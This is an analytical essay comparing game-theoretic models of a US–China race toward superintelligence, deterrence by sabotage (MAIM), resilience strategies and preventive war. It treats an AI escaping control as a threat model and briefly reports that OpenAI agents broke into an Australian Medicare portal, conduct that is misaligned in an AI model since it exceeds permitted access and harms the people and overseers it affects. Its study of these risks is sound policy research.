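Total enemies in Armstrong's model consider a disaster no worse than losing the race. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption. Their paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it can be built safely. In their model, two states each choose once between racing and pausing, and five quantities determine the result.

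- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's head start in computing power, research and wealth. It is 0 when the rivals are equal.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe defeat is worth 1 − W, so when W is 1 the loser gets nothing. Fear of a rival's weapons enters the model here.
- The cost of lost control, C, is the harm to each state if the winner's system escapes, whichever state built it.
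- Uncertainty, σ, is how easily the follower could win despite the gap.
- Safety, s, is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, so a racing state that wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe.

If s₁ is a state's own safety level and s₂ is its rival's, the state's expected payoff is:

P(win) × [s₁ − (1 − s₁)C] + P(lose) × [s₂(1 − W) − (1 − s₂)C]

When both states make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). A state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^B, where B = (1 − s)/σ. If σ is 0.2, its odds roughly double, so its chance of winning rises from 50 to 68 percent if the rivals are otherwise equal.

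A state should pause when C is high enough, and how high depends on what its rival does. Let q be the state's chance of losing if both make the same choice. If the rival pauses, the state should pause too when:

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1

If the rival races, the state should still pause when:

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × q − 1

Both thresholds rise with q, so a state that expects to lose needs a greater fear of catastrophe before it will pause. Setting W at 1 and σ at 0.2 gives these results:

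| Outcome | Equal rivals | Leader ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | C below 0.76 | C below 0.70 |
| Both race or both pause, depending on trust | C from 0.76 to 2.16 | Does not occur |
| Leader pauses, follower races | Does not occur | C from 0.70 to 1.57 |
| Both pause | C above 2.16 | C above 1.57 |

Roussel and colleagues call these outcomes Preemption, Trust, Subversion and Safe Harmony.

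The trust that equal rivals need in order to pause falls quickly as C rises. At a C of 1, a state should pause only if it is about 70 percent sure that its rival will too. At a C of 2, it needs to be only 6 percent sure. Diplomats trying to arrange a pause could therefore achieve a lot by convincing both governments that an escape would be terrible, even if neither came to trust the other more.

Once the gap exceeds about 0.12, trust no longer decides the outcome, and the leader pauses alone over a range of C. With a gap of 0.2 and a C of 1, if the follower races, the leader gets 0.50 by pausing and 0.47 by racing. Pausing cuts the leader's chance of winning from 73 to 56 percent, but if it wins, its system won't escape. If the leader pauses, the follower gets 0.31 by racing and 0.27 by pausing, because racing alone raises its chance of winning from 27 to 44 percent. The margins are small,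 but one side's caution can encourage the other to take risks.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some evidence that fits this pattern. Participants who were behind in a simplified race were more inclined to choose unsafe development, and participants also responded to what their opponent had done in the previous round. They were not making decisions for a state, so the experiment supports the direction of the effect but not its size.

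The two fears work against each other in the formula. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, equal rivals can sustain a pause once C reaches 0.23, and when C is above 1.22 they pause without needing to trust each other. So if James Fearon is right that the winner could not disarm a nuclear power, pausing becomes much easier to justify. Confidence that a sprint will succeed has the opposite effect. With W back at 1 and σ at 0.1, racing alone gives an equal rival an 82 percent chance of winning. Both then race if C is below 1.59, and they need trust to pause until C reaches 8.86.

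### How much risk leaders would accept

C is easier to judge as a tolerance for risk. Suppose a leader faces certain defeat but can take a gamble that ends in either victory or catastrophe. When W is 1, the highest chance of catastrophe the leader should accept is 1/(1 + C).

Someone who thinks "better dead than Red" would accept any chance of catastrophe. If defeat and catastrophe are equally bad, C is 0, and if catastrophe is preferable, C is negative. Equal rivals with a C of 0 always race in this model. Katzke and Futerman describe a government that reasons this way. It sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if it doesn't. It treats Chinese dominance and human extinction as equally bad, so it takes the smaller risk and builds.

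A leader doesn't have to be very cautious for pausing to be the better choice in the model. A C of 0.76 corresponds to accepting a 57 percent chance of catastrophe in the imagined gamble, and a C of 2.16 to accepting 32 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in a race might tolerate a "double-digit risk" of losing control. An official who would accept 10 percent has a C of 9, and in the model that official should pause even if an equal rival races. Racing only improves the odds of winning, so it justifies less risk than it would if it turned certain defeat into certain victory. But if σ is 0.1 and a sprint is more likely to settle the contest, a tolerance just above 10 percent is enough to make a state race against a racing rival.

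The usual historical comparison is with the physicist Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project. In 1942 some of his colleagues worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Katzke and Futerman, citing a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, quote Compton as preferring "the slavery of the Nazis" to any chance of ending humanity. Buck also wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower.

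The three-in-a-million figure is doubtful. Hans Bethe, who headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, wrote in 1976 that there had never been such a probability, because ignition was impossible. Buck's article is reasonable evidence that Compton said he would put humanity's survival ahead of victory, but it doesn't show that the project followed that limit. A 15 percent risk would be 50,000 times the limit. The physicists could also calculate whether the air would burn, whereas nobody can yet calculate the chance that a superintelligence would escape.

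In practice, a state's incentives depend on what its present leaders believe. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control is rising. They cite a 2023 open letter calling for a pause, which drew over 30,000 signatures, a poll in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe, and the safety institutes that several governments founded after the Bletchley Park summit in Britain.

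This is good evidence about researchers and the public, but weaker evidence about the people who would have to order a pause. Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which corresponds to a W close to 1 in the model. They add that in early 2025 his administration set out to dismiss all probationary federal employees, a group that included most of the government's AI staff. A government also sacrifices far less by founding a safety institute than by giving up a lead.

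### What the thresholds leave out

The threshold of 0.76 is less precise than it looks. Roussel and colleagues base the 15 percent risk partly on a survey in which between 38 and 51 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of extremely bad outcomes, but those researchers were not comparing a race with a pause. If racing carried a 5 percent risk, equal rivals would race when C is below 1.21 and would need trust to pause when C is between 1.21 and 1.70. The formula also ties danger to speed, so a safer race is always a slower one, whereas real shortcuts may be dangerous without saving much time.

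In this model, one of the two states always wins, even when both pause, so a pause is a safe way to finish the contest rather than a lasting halt. The leader can therefore pause and still expect to win, while a follower that pauses accepts probable defeat. A permanent moratorium would deny victory to both, which might make it more appealing than a pause to the follower and less appealing to the leader.

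Roussel and colleagues acknowledge three simplifications: the states choose only once, know the gap between them and agree about how bad an escape would be. The last assumption matters a great deal. If one of two equal rivals has a C of 0.5, it will race whatever the other does. The other, with a C of 1, would have been willing to join a pause, but it should now race too. It should hold back only if its C is above 2.16. One reckless government can therefore draw a moderately cautious one into a race, though not a very cautious one.

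People in real governments also have their own incentives. An American president facing an election within four years may care more about being seen to fall behind than about a risk that might not materialise until after the election. And a state in this model can't spy on its rival or damage its data centres, so it can respond to a race only by speeding up or standing aside.

### Two models from RAND

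Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, start with two identical countries that choose between steady and accelerated development. The first to build AGI gets A and the other gets B, which is smaller. If one country accelerates alone, the steady one still has a chance x of coming first, where x is less than half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c. Everything then depends on whether c is larger than:

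(0.5 − x)(A − B)

This is what a country gains by accelerating alone. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.3, the gain is 1.6. When c is below 1.6, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. When c is above 1.6, they are in a coordination game much like the trust game, and both can stick to steady development if each expects the other to.

However large c becomes, a country in this model should always accelerate if its rival does. Both will bear c anyway, so steady development only reduces the country's chance of coming first. In Roussel's model, by contrast, a state with a high enough C pauses even against a racing rival, because the catastrophe happens only if a racing state wins. The models differ on whether a second racer adds to the danger. In the first model, one reckless country already makes disaster as likely as it can be, so a second adds no risk. That seems too pessimistic for loss of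 control, since two hurried projects create two systems that might escape. Abraham and colleagues recognise that their results would change if the risk were greater when both countries accelerated.

They also consider a race that lasts many rounds, with AGI arriving by chance in one of them. In the meantime, countries earn returns from ordinary AI. Let p be the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round. Steady development is stable if the ordinary return from both countries being steady exceeds the return from accelerating alone by more than:

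[(1 − p)/p] × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c]

With the same numbers and c at 1, the second bracket is 0.6. Steady development then needs an advantage in ordinary returns of 0.07 if AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each round, and 0.6 if the chance is 50 percent. Countries in a prisoner's dilemma may therefore cooperate while AGI looks distant and stop cooperating when it looks close. A country can also threaten to accelerate forever if its rival does so once, but the threat is weak when the next round may be the last, and it requires some way of detecting that the rival has accelerated.

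Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also published by RAND, reaches a gloomier conclusion because his players can sabotage each other. In his first game, the US and Chinese economies would grow fastest if the two countries cooperated, but both choose sabotage. He then adds repeated play, possible pre-emptive strikes and "wonder weapons" produced by AGI breakthroughs, and each makes the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible when he includes risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse and misalignment.

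Repeated interaction helps cooperation in one RAND model and harms it in the other, so rivals won't necessarily learn to trust each other by meeting again. More importantly, in both models, as in Roussel's, fear of a shared disaster can make restraint worthwhile for selfish states. Fear of the rival's success pushes them towards racing instead.

### Whether racing would make a country safer

Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that the United States should respond to the danger of losing control by racing, so that it has a lead it can use to work on safety. According to Rendall and colleagues, he also expected Washington to use its strong position to oversee an international safety regime. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank critical of a pause, warned that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It noted that shortly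 after prominent scientists called for a prohibition, the head of Alibaba had announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with investments of over $53 billion.

The model partly supports Aschenbrenner. Against a racing rival, a state that is 0.2 ahead should pause once C reaches 0.70, whereas a state level with its rival should keep racing until C reaches 2.16. A leader loses less by being cautious. But a country must first race to gain that lead, and it takes on the risks of racing before it gets any of the safety it hopes for. With a lead of about seven months, an American laboratory could pause for at most that long before a Chinese one caught up, and for less if spies had stolen its work.

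Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, China has strong reasons to interfere with an American project. It would leave the project alone only if it didn't understand the stakes, didn't know how far the Americans had got, or thought it might win itself. If China thinks it might win, the race is close, and the United States has no comfortable lead to use for safety work. If China doesn't understand the stakes, it isn't racing, and they conclude that the United States doesn't need to race either. That conclusion doesn't necessarily follow, since the United States might race because it expected China to understand the stakes later. Rendall and colleagues similarly object that Aschenbrenner's plan requires the United States to reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war and then to make China accept American terms.

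W and C are also linked. Katzke and Futerman point out that the rapid progress needed for a decisive advantage would also make the system hardest to control, and that losing control of a system able to defeat a nuclear power would be terrible. A government that believes W is close to 1 should therefore also believe that C is large. If it races because it thinks superintelligence could overpower China's armed forces, it can't easily treat the system's escape as a moderate setback.

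Supporters of racing can reasonably reply that slowing AI development may slow safety research too, because safety researchers learn more from powerful systems than from weak ones, and powerful systems can do some of the research themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept part of this. But if a race doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to work with the systems at each level of capability before the next ones replace them. Much safety research also consists of tests that show when a system is becoming dangerous, which are of little use to a country unwilling to stop. Laws and international agreements also take time, and better AI may not speed them up much.

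The reply about research therefore supports reaching a useful level of capability quickly and then staying there for a while. This is close to what Aschenbrenner wants. It works only if a government is willing to stop when its lead seems most valuable, and that will be hard for a government that has spent years justifying haste by the danger of falling behind.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express their conclusion by changing the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma. They cut the payoff when both states race from 2 to 1 because a race increases so many risks, and they cut the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because the winner might not be able to dominate anyone. Racing alone is then no better than mutual restraint, which is also worth 3. The new payoffs show what follows from their judgements but are not evidence for those judgements. If racing alone were worth 3.1, the prisoner's dilemma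 would return. Their case could also be stronger than these payoffs make it, because they note that extinction might be substantially worse than a rival's dominance, and the payoffs don't reflect this.

Agreement among the critics of racing is also weaker evidence than it seems, because their papers are not all independent. Leonard Dung co-wrote *Against racing to AGI*, Roussel's paper and the paper by Rendall and colleagues.

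Their most practical argument is that racing may prompt a rival to race when it otherwise wouldn't. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum saw no real race between governments, since states were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between countries, and anyone could download many of the leading models. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues added that Washington had loosened its controls on advanced chips, even allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 to China under certain conditions. A government determined to win above all else would be unlikely to let its rival buy these chips. Alibaba's plans show that some Chinese companies want superintelligence, but not that China has a national crash programme to build it.

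Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race whatever happens. They think such certainty is unrealistic, because a state that holds back gives its rival less reason to hurry and can still use threats or agreements to slow the rival down.

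## Deterring a rival's project by threatening sabotage

A government that fears a rival's AI project but doesn't want to race can threaten to sabotage the project. This is the idea behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If every government expects its rivals to sabotage its project as soon as it rushes for superintelligence, none has much reason to rush.

### How the threat would work

A state that relied on MAIM would go through four stages.

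1. It watches the rival's laboratories and data centres through satellites, hackers and spies.
2. It judges whether a project there has crossed a line. The main line that Hendrycks and colleagues propose is an intelligence recursion.
3. It warns the rival to stop the project or let inspectors in.
4. If the rival carries on, the state interferes covertly at first, then turns to open cyberattacks and eventually to strikes on data centres. The last resort is wider hostilities against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

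Escalating slowly gives the rival chances to back down and lets the attacker find out whether a small operation is enough before trying a bigger one. The threat of sabotage might make an attack unnecessary. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that countries expecting sabotage might police their own developers.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to MAIM's critics, argue that states can already carry out threats to sabotage a rival's AI project. Frontier models run on billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Most laboratories have lax security, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. A developer would fall behind its competitors while fixing these weaknesses. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to preserve some of this vulnerability by agreeing not to harden their projects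 in ways that would look like a drastic escalation.

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, but nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack, whereas under MAIM a state disables a rival's project because of what it might produce, even though nobody has attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), Wildeford and Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, list seven features that make nuclear deterrence reliable. An attack is an unmistakable red line, and the victim can see it coming and knows who launched it. The victim's own weapons would survive and get through. Nuclear weapons don't launch themselves, and both sides understand all of this. Wildeford and Delaney find that MAIM lacks four of these features and may lack the other three.

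Hendrycks and Khoja reply that some items on the list are irrelevant, because sabotage doesn't require a force that can survive a first strike, and a developer can fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out. Both points are true, but anonymous sabotage is a poor way to send a warning, because a government can't negotiate an end to the attacks if it doesn't know who is responsible.

MAIM also has a deadline that nuclear deterrence lacks. A state threatening sabotage has to act before the rival's AI is good enough to defend the project or win a war, whereas a nuclear power can wait because its missiles will deter as well next year as they do now. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND criticised MAIM in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Mazarr restates one of their points in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026),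 that a state which reaches superintelligence before anyone attacks it can prevent the attack altogether. The threat therefore gives a rival a reason to hurry, which is the opposite of its purpose.

### What states will do and what they should do

Hendrycks and colleagues predict that states will behave in this way, and they also recommend that states work to make the standoff stable. Wildeford and Delaney complained that the paper blurred the two claims. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (2025), later separated them. For simplicity he assumes that the United States leads and China threatens sabotage, though the logic would be the same with the roles reversed. His version of the prediction has three premises:

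1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
2. If China expects this, it will sabotage American AI badly enough to delay it by at least six months.
3. If China does so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

Delaney gives the first premise a probability of about 70 percent and the other two about 60 percent each, so the chance that all three hold is about 25 percent. The same figures imply a 42 percent chance of serious sabotage and a 17 percent chance that it happens and the United States doesn't back down. The outcomes in that 17 percent range from continued work in fortified data centres to nuclear war.

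These are one analyst's estimates, and the second premise counts only attacks that take place. As Delaney recognises, if Washington expected China to attack and expected to give in, it might never visibly race. China would then have succeeded without attacking. The first premise is also uncertain, because influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, China may be taken by surprise.

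Delaney compares three possible futures to decide whether states should encourage MAIM. In one, sabotage leads to nuclear war. In another, threats lead to a long joint slowdown, and the United States and China share whatever future follows. In the third, China does nothing and the United States races ahead alone. Someone who thinks safe superintelligence is nearly impossible without a long pause may accept some risk of war to get one. Someone who thinks making superintelligence safe is easy, or who can't bear to share the future with the Chinese Communist Party, probably won't accept that risk.

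The two views call for opposite policies. A supporter of MAIM would build data centres in remote places, so that an attack killed fewer people, and would avoid the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could see what the project was doing. But security weaknesses that reassure a foreign government may also help thieves. An opponent would fortify data centres, spread training across many sites and promise severe retaliation. Delaney favours some measures whichever view is right, including research on verifying an agreement and aligning AI systems.

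If states are going to attack threatening projects anyway, the recommended red lines and gradual escalation ladder should make those attacks less dangerous. But if they would mostly have done nothing, teaching them to prepare for sabotage could cause a war. Mowshowitz finds it strange to assume that MAIM is the default. He argues that states have rarely attacked to stop a rival's weapons programme, even when it would have made strategic sense, and that North Korea correctly gambled that nobody would go far enough to stop it from building a bomb. He still thinks governments should develop the ability to adopt MAIM in case they need it.

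### What a threat can and cannot deter

A threat of sabotage can persuade leaders to abandon a bid for dominance if they expect the consequences to be too severe. Leaders don't choose to lose control of an AI, so a threat can only influence their earlier decision to take that risk, for example by starting recursive self-improvement before anyone knows how to control it.

Warnings about loss of control will do little to sway leaders who believe their own system is safe. Suppose Beijing threatens to sabotage an American recursion unless Washington stops it, on the grounds that the AI might escape. If American officials privately put the chance of an escape at 20 percent, they already have a reason to stop, and the threat gives them another. If they think the chance is close to zero, they will suspect that China only wants time to catch up. They might still give in, but only to save their data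 centres. The governments most likely to cause an accident through overconfidence are therefore among the hardest to persuade.

For the threat to be credible, the rival must also believe that the state would carry it out despite the risk of war. The rival's leaders will usually find fear of domination a more convincing motive than fear of losing control of AI. If American politicians describe superintelligence as a route to permanent military superiority, they can easily understand why China might take great risks to prevent it. Leaders who think an AI escape is science fiction can still accept that motive, but they will doubt that anyone would risk a nuclear war to prevent an escape.

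Other countries may worry more about loss of control than about deliberate weaponisation. Britain and Japan have little reason to help sabotage an American project just to preserve Chinese power. But Hendrycks and Khoja point out that even allies would have good reason to fear a recursion, because a loss of control would endanger them too. A threat based on the danger of an accident could therefore win support from governments that would never join an attempt to contain the United States. Pressure from allies might also work on a president who would refuse to give in to Beijing.

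The credibility of a threat also depends on who makes it. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to attack a leading project, because Russia cannot otherwise compete in AI. China might hope to stay close behind by copying American advances. If Washington thinks so, it will find a Chinese threat based on fear of domination less believable.

The state making the threat can restrain its own developers to show that it really fears an accident. If it sabotaged a rival's recursion while running one itself, it could plausibly claim to fear domination, but its talk of safety would be unconvincing. Delaney expects that if China were worried enough to attack, it would probably also accept limits on its own AI in exchange for an American slowdown. That would make it easier for Washington to agree.

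Fear of an accident also gives leaders a more dignified way to give in. Wildeford and Delaney warn that an American government that negotiated under threat could look weak. Delaney suggests that it could say it had slowed down because of its own safety concerns. That explanation might be true, and it would be easier to defend at home because it would not mention China.

The two fears also differ in what would satisfy the state making the threat. A rival could ease fears of an accident by letting outsiders test its safety methods, but successful tests might worsen fears of domination by showing that the rival could reliably direct its system. If a state believes a rival is dangerous whether or not it keeps control, better safety would not satisfy that state, and it would have to demand a halt or limits on what the rival could build. The threat of sabotage would then give the rival no reason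 to improve safety.

MAIM could even make an accident more likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that under a deterrence regime each state would want AI that strongly favoured its own side while policing its rivals. Training systems this way might encourage them to seek power. But a regime that slowed development would give researchers more time, so the overall effect on safety would depend on how they used it.

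### Whether anyone could see the line being crossed

David Abecassis argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that MAIM's reasoning is circular. The paper was published by MIRI, a research institute that favours much earlier limits on AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to demand inspections by threatening sabotage, but a threat to punish a recursion has little force if the state cannot tell when one has begun, and it may need inspectors to find out. The state could instead threaten unrelated targets until its rival let inspectors in, which would be blackmail on a scale he calls unprecedented.

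Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies already spy on foreign AI projects and that inspections could later add to what the spies find. This is reasonable for buildings. Satellites can photograph a data centre, but the pictures don't show whether people or AIs are doing the research inside. Abecassis adds that even developers struggle to predict what their next model will be able to do, and that a model's abilities can grow considerably after its main training. OpenAI took weeks to discover that one of its own agents had broken into an Australian Medicare portal, and a foreign agency would have less information than OpenAI did.

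Sabotage would also have to work quickly. Abecassis worries that a recursion could finish before anyone identified it and responded. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months or years, which would give rivals plenty of time. Even so, if a government took two months to respond, a project moving at ten times the usual pace would make 20 months of ordinary progress in that time.

The line is also blurred, because AI already helps human researchers and its share of the work can grow a little with each new model until people contribute almost nothing. Critics compare this to salami slicing, in which a state takes so little at a time that no single gain seems worth fighting over.

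Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly how destructive it would have to be, and rivals seem unwilling to test it. Delaney gives the example of Russian pilots near NATO territory, who don't know exactly what would get them shot down but have reason to be careful. Governments could also discuss their limits as technology changed, and a rival would learn from an early act of sabotage that it had gone too far.

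These examples show that a state can leave its response vague, but not that deterrence works when the state can't tell whether anything has happened. If a cyberattack shut down the American power grid, everyone would notice, even if they disagreed about what to do next. A recursion might cause no visible change, even at the data centre.

Abecassis would therefore draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power. Chip factories and large data centres are easier to count than acts of automated research. An early line would also leave time to stop a project before it could escape human control or become a weapon. However, states would have to give up some of the benefits of advanced AI, and much ordinary business would cross the line.

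Both sides also have to know that the line exists. Wildeford and Delaney note that states see training an AI as normal and firing missiles at a data centre as outrageous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that someone important may always fail to get the message. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that attitudes will change as officials grasp the stakes, and that mutual assured destruction would also have sounded absurd in 1930. Attitudes probably can change, but governments had years after 1945 to work out what nuclear weapons meant, and may have much less time after a recursion begins.

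### Whether sabotage would do more than delay

Abecassis doubts that sabotage could reliably stop a project. A developer that noticed interference with a training run could restart from an earlier saved copy, and one that lost some of its hardware could shut down the rest before the damage spread. In the planning exercises he has seen, the American and Chinese teams often secretly sabotaged each other's projects, and both continued at a slower pace. He acknowledges that this evidence comes from a small sample of people playing a game.

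Rehman and his co-authors think physical attacks would have similar limits. In Mazarr's summary, neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Delaney points out that computing power is currently very concentrated, so an attacker might be able to cause a serious delay by hitting fewer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect this advantage to shrink as better chips and algorithms let developers do more with less hardware.

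Rehman and his co-authors also argue that the threat may not deter a determined rival even if sabotage works. A state that ignores the threat loses at most roughly what it would lose by giving up its project. Suppose, as an invented example, that superintelligence is worth 100 to a state, trying to build it costs 5, and giving up is worth 0. The state should try unless sabotage has at least a 95 percent chance of working. If it also expects to lose 50 in punishment for trying, a 45 percent chance is enough to deter it.

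Abecassis expects MAIM to shift from denial towards punishment. Threatening only the rival's project would work as a deterrent only if sabotage were almost certain to succeed, so a state would be tempted to threaten other targets too. Punishment makes escalation more likely, and the state carrying it out might be attacking a country that had not yet harmed anyone.

A narrower demand would make deterrence easier. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to tie their threats to the riskiest methods, especially a recursion, so that a rival has a reason to choose safer ones. Suppose the state in the example could keep ordinary AI worth 40 if it gave up the recursion, and successful sabotage would destroy both. A 55 percent chance of successful sabotage would then be enough to deter it without further punishment. But compliance with a narrow demand is harder to check, because the same computers can run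 ordinary AI and a recursion.

Hendrycks and Khoja also think MAIM could be useful against a rival that refused to stop. The rival would have to spend money protecting its project, which would slow the project down. Rejecting talks and inspections would also make the rival's intentions clearer. Fortified data centres could be misleading evidence of those intentions, though, since a company might only want to keep out criminals.

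How useful a delay is depends on which threat the state fears. If it fears domination, six months may be enough to catch up with its rival. A delay reduces the risk of losing control only if someone uses the time to make the system safer. A rival that spent those months repairing damage, then rushed to make up the lost time, might end up more dangerous than before.

Some forms of interference could also reduce one danger while increasing the other. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of MAIM suggests that stealing a rival's model could count as sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two states. A state that stole a model because it feared domination would be safer from that threat, but two governments would then have a system that might escape. Delaney notes that China might tamper with an American model, or merely claim to have tampered with it, so that Washington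 could not trust it with military work. That might prevent an attack, but a model with hidden faults could also be harder to control. A state that mainly feared an accident would want to stop the system from running rather than make it less reliable.

### Whether the two sides could avoid war

A threat of sabotage may fail because the rival can threaten to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, under which the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might accept the chance of American domination rather than risk a nuclear war. If American leaders expected this, they would ignore China's threat of sabotage.

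The opposite danger is that both governments take the threats very seriously. Rehman and his co-authors imagine each side studying the other's AI with "an intensity verging on paranoia", unsure when the critical moment would come. A rumour about a training run could then lead to an attack on a project that was years from success. The attack might look like the start of a larger war, especially if it hit a data centre that also served the armed forces.

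Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information and sudden breakthroughs could cause a war, but they blame this risk on the race to superintelligence rather than on MAIM. They think clear warnings and a gradual escalation ladder would reduce the danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that a race would also raise the risk of escalation. A fair test of MAIM would therefore compare it with an uncontrolled race, not with peace. The test would also compare MAIM with a negotiated halt, though Hendrycks and Khoja think wary governments would reject a voluntary halt unless they could detect and stop cheating.

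They also argue that a bid for total dominance could count as an act of war, which would make the threat of sabotage a form of self-defence. Rehman and his co-authors call that threat "unilateral and coercive". International law mostly supports these critics while the project is unfinished. A state that claimed an AI was about to escape would need evidence, and there is no agreed test for such a claim.

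The threat of sabotage may be most useful as a way to push governments to negotiate. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes checking where chips are and using AI to help inspect data centres. If two governments could use these measures to confirm that neither was running a recursion, they would have less need to rely on espionage or plan attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence as the most likely route to such an arrangement, because governments rarely accept intrusive inspections without a strong reason. They hope MAIM would hold back dangerous projects for some years while governments built something more stable.

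### Two alternatives based on resilience

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different speeds in different fields, without giving either country a sudden and complete advantage. If he is right, the main danger is a growing series of serious but separate incidents, and bombing data centres would do little to prevent them.

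Mazarr's strategy, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, has four parts. The first is restraint, backed by public promises and cooperation on shared dangers such as AI-assisted bioterrorism. The second is better intelligence about foreign projects and early signs of misuse or loss of control. The third is continued investment in AI, so that the United States does not fall far behind. The fourth and most important is to strengthen the country's power grids, computer networks and emergency services, and to disperse and protect its AI infrastructure. He includes research on alignment and control in this part.

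The strategy offers limited protection against both threats. Staying close to a rival in AI and keeping the ability to retaliate would make it harder for that rival to use its AI as a weapon. Better defences would limit the harm from an escaped system, if it was not too capable. Mazarr predicted that AI would soon begin to cause a series of alarming incidents, including losses of control, and the break-ins by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 broadly fit that description. But his strategy would not stop a rival from starting a recursion. If one led to superintelligence within months, promises and stronger power grids would be weak protection against either threat. Continued American investment could also keep the race going.

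Mazarr recognises that leaders might expect a sudden transition, though he doesn't. He thinks experience will show them that progress is gradual and uneven, and that this will calm them. Until then, a promise not to attack might not reassure a government that expects its rival to break the promise as soon as it has the means.

Frelinger and Mueller call their alternative AGI Rideout. Like Mazarr, they draw on the Cold War, when the superpowers' rivalry became more stable. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons as they appeared, without trying to win the race or slow it down. They aim to avoid a strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course development takes, and to leave leaders with as many options as possible afterwards.

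Rideout mainly addresses weaponisation. If a rival knew that the United States could survive an attack and quickly counter its new weapons, it would have less reason to start a war. The strategy protects only indirectly against a loss of control, because it doesn't limit how fast anyone moves towards a dangerous system. Resilience would still help with smaller accidents. RAND argued in July 2026 that resilience becomes more important as AI risks grow more severe and spread more easily through infrastructure and supply chains. But no amount of spare capacity would protect a country from an escaped superintelligence that could overpower it.

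Both alternatives conflict with MAIM over what to do with data centres. Mazarr would hide, disperse and fortify them so that nobody is tempted to strike first, whereas MAIM requires them to stay visible and vulnerable enough for a rival to disable. If Washington followed Mazarr's advice while Beijing believed in MAIM, the United States could bury a data centre to keep the peace and lead Chinese officials to conclude that they had only months left to destroy it.

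## Attacking a rival's project before it succeeds

A government that thinks it has only months left to destroy a rival's data centre is considering a preventive attack. Such an attack is useful only if it stops or delays the project, unlike MAIM's standing threat, which works best if nobody has to carry it out. States have often fought for this kind of reason. Fearon (1995) points out in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that the historian A. J. P. Taylor thought every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon, who also doubts that AI could disarm a nuclear power, gives the explanation of preventive war that most writers on AI start from.

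### Why a rising state cannot promise restraint

War destroys things that both sides value, so two states should be able to find a settlement that each prefers to fighting. A state that is growing stronger has a particular reason to offer one, since it doesn't want to be attacked while it is still weak. Fearon argues that the difficulty is getting that state to keep the deal later. Once it is stronger, it can demand better terms, and no higher authority will hold it to its promise. Its rival knows this in advance. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

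In his model, two states dispute something worth 1 a year. The rising state's chance of winning a war is p₁ now and p₂ from next year on. War costs the declining state c, and δ is how much either state values a benefit next year compared with the same benefit today. As long as the rising state's later demands fall short of everything, the declining state should attack now if:

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

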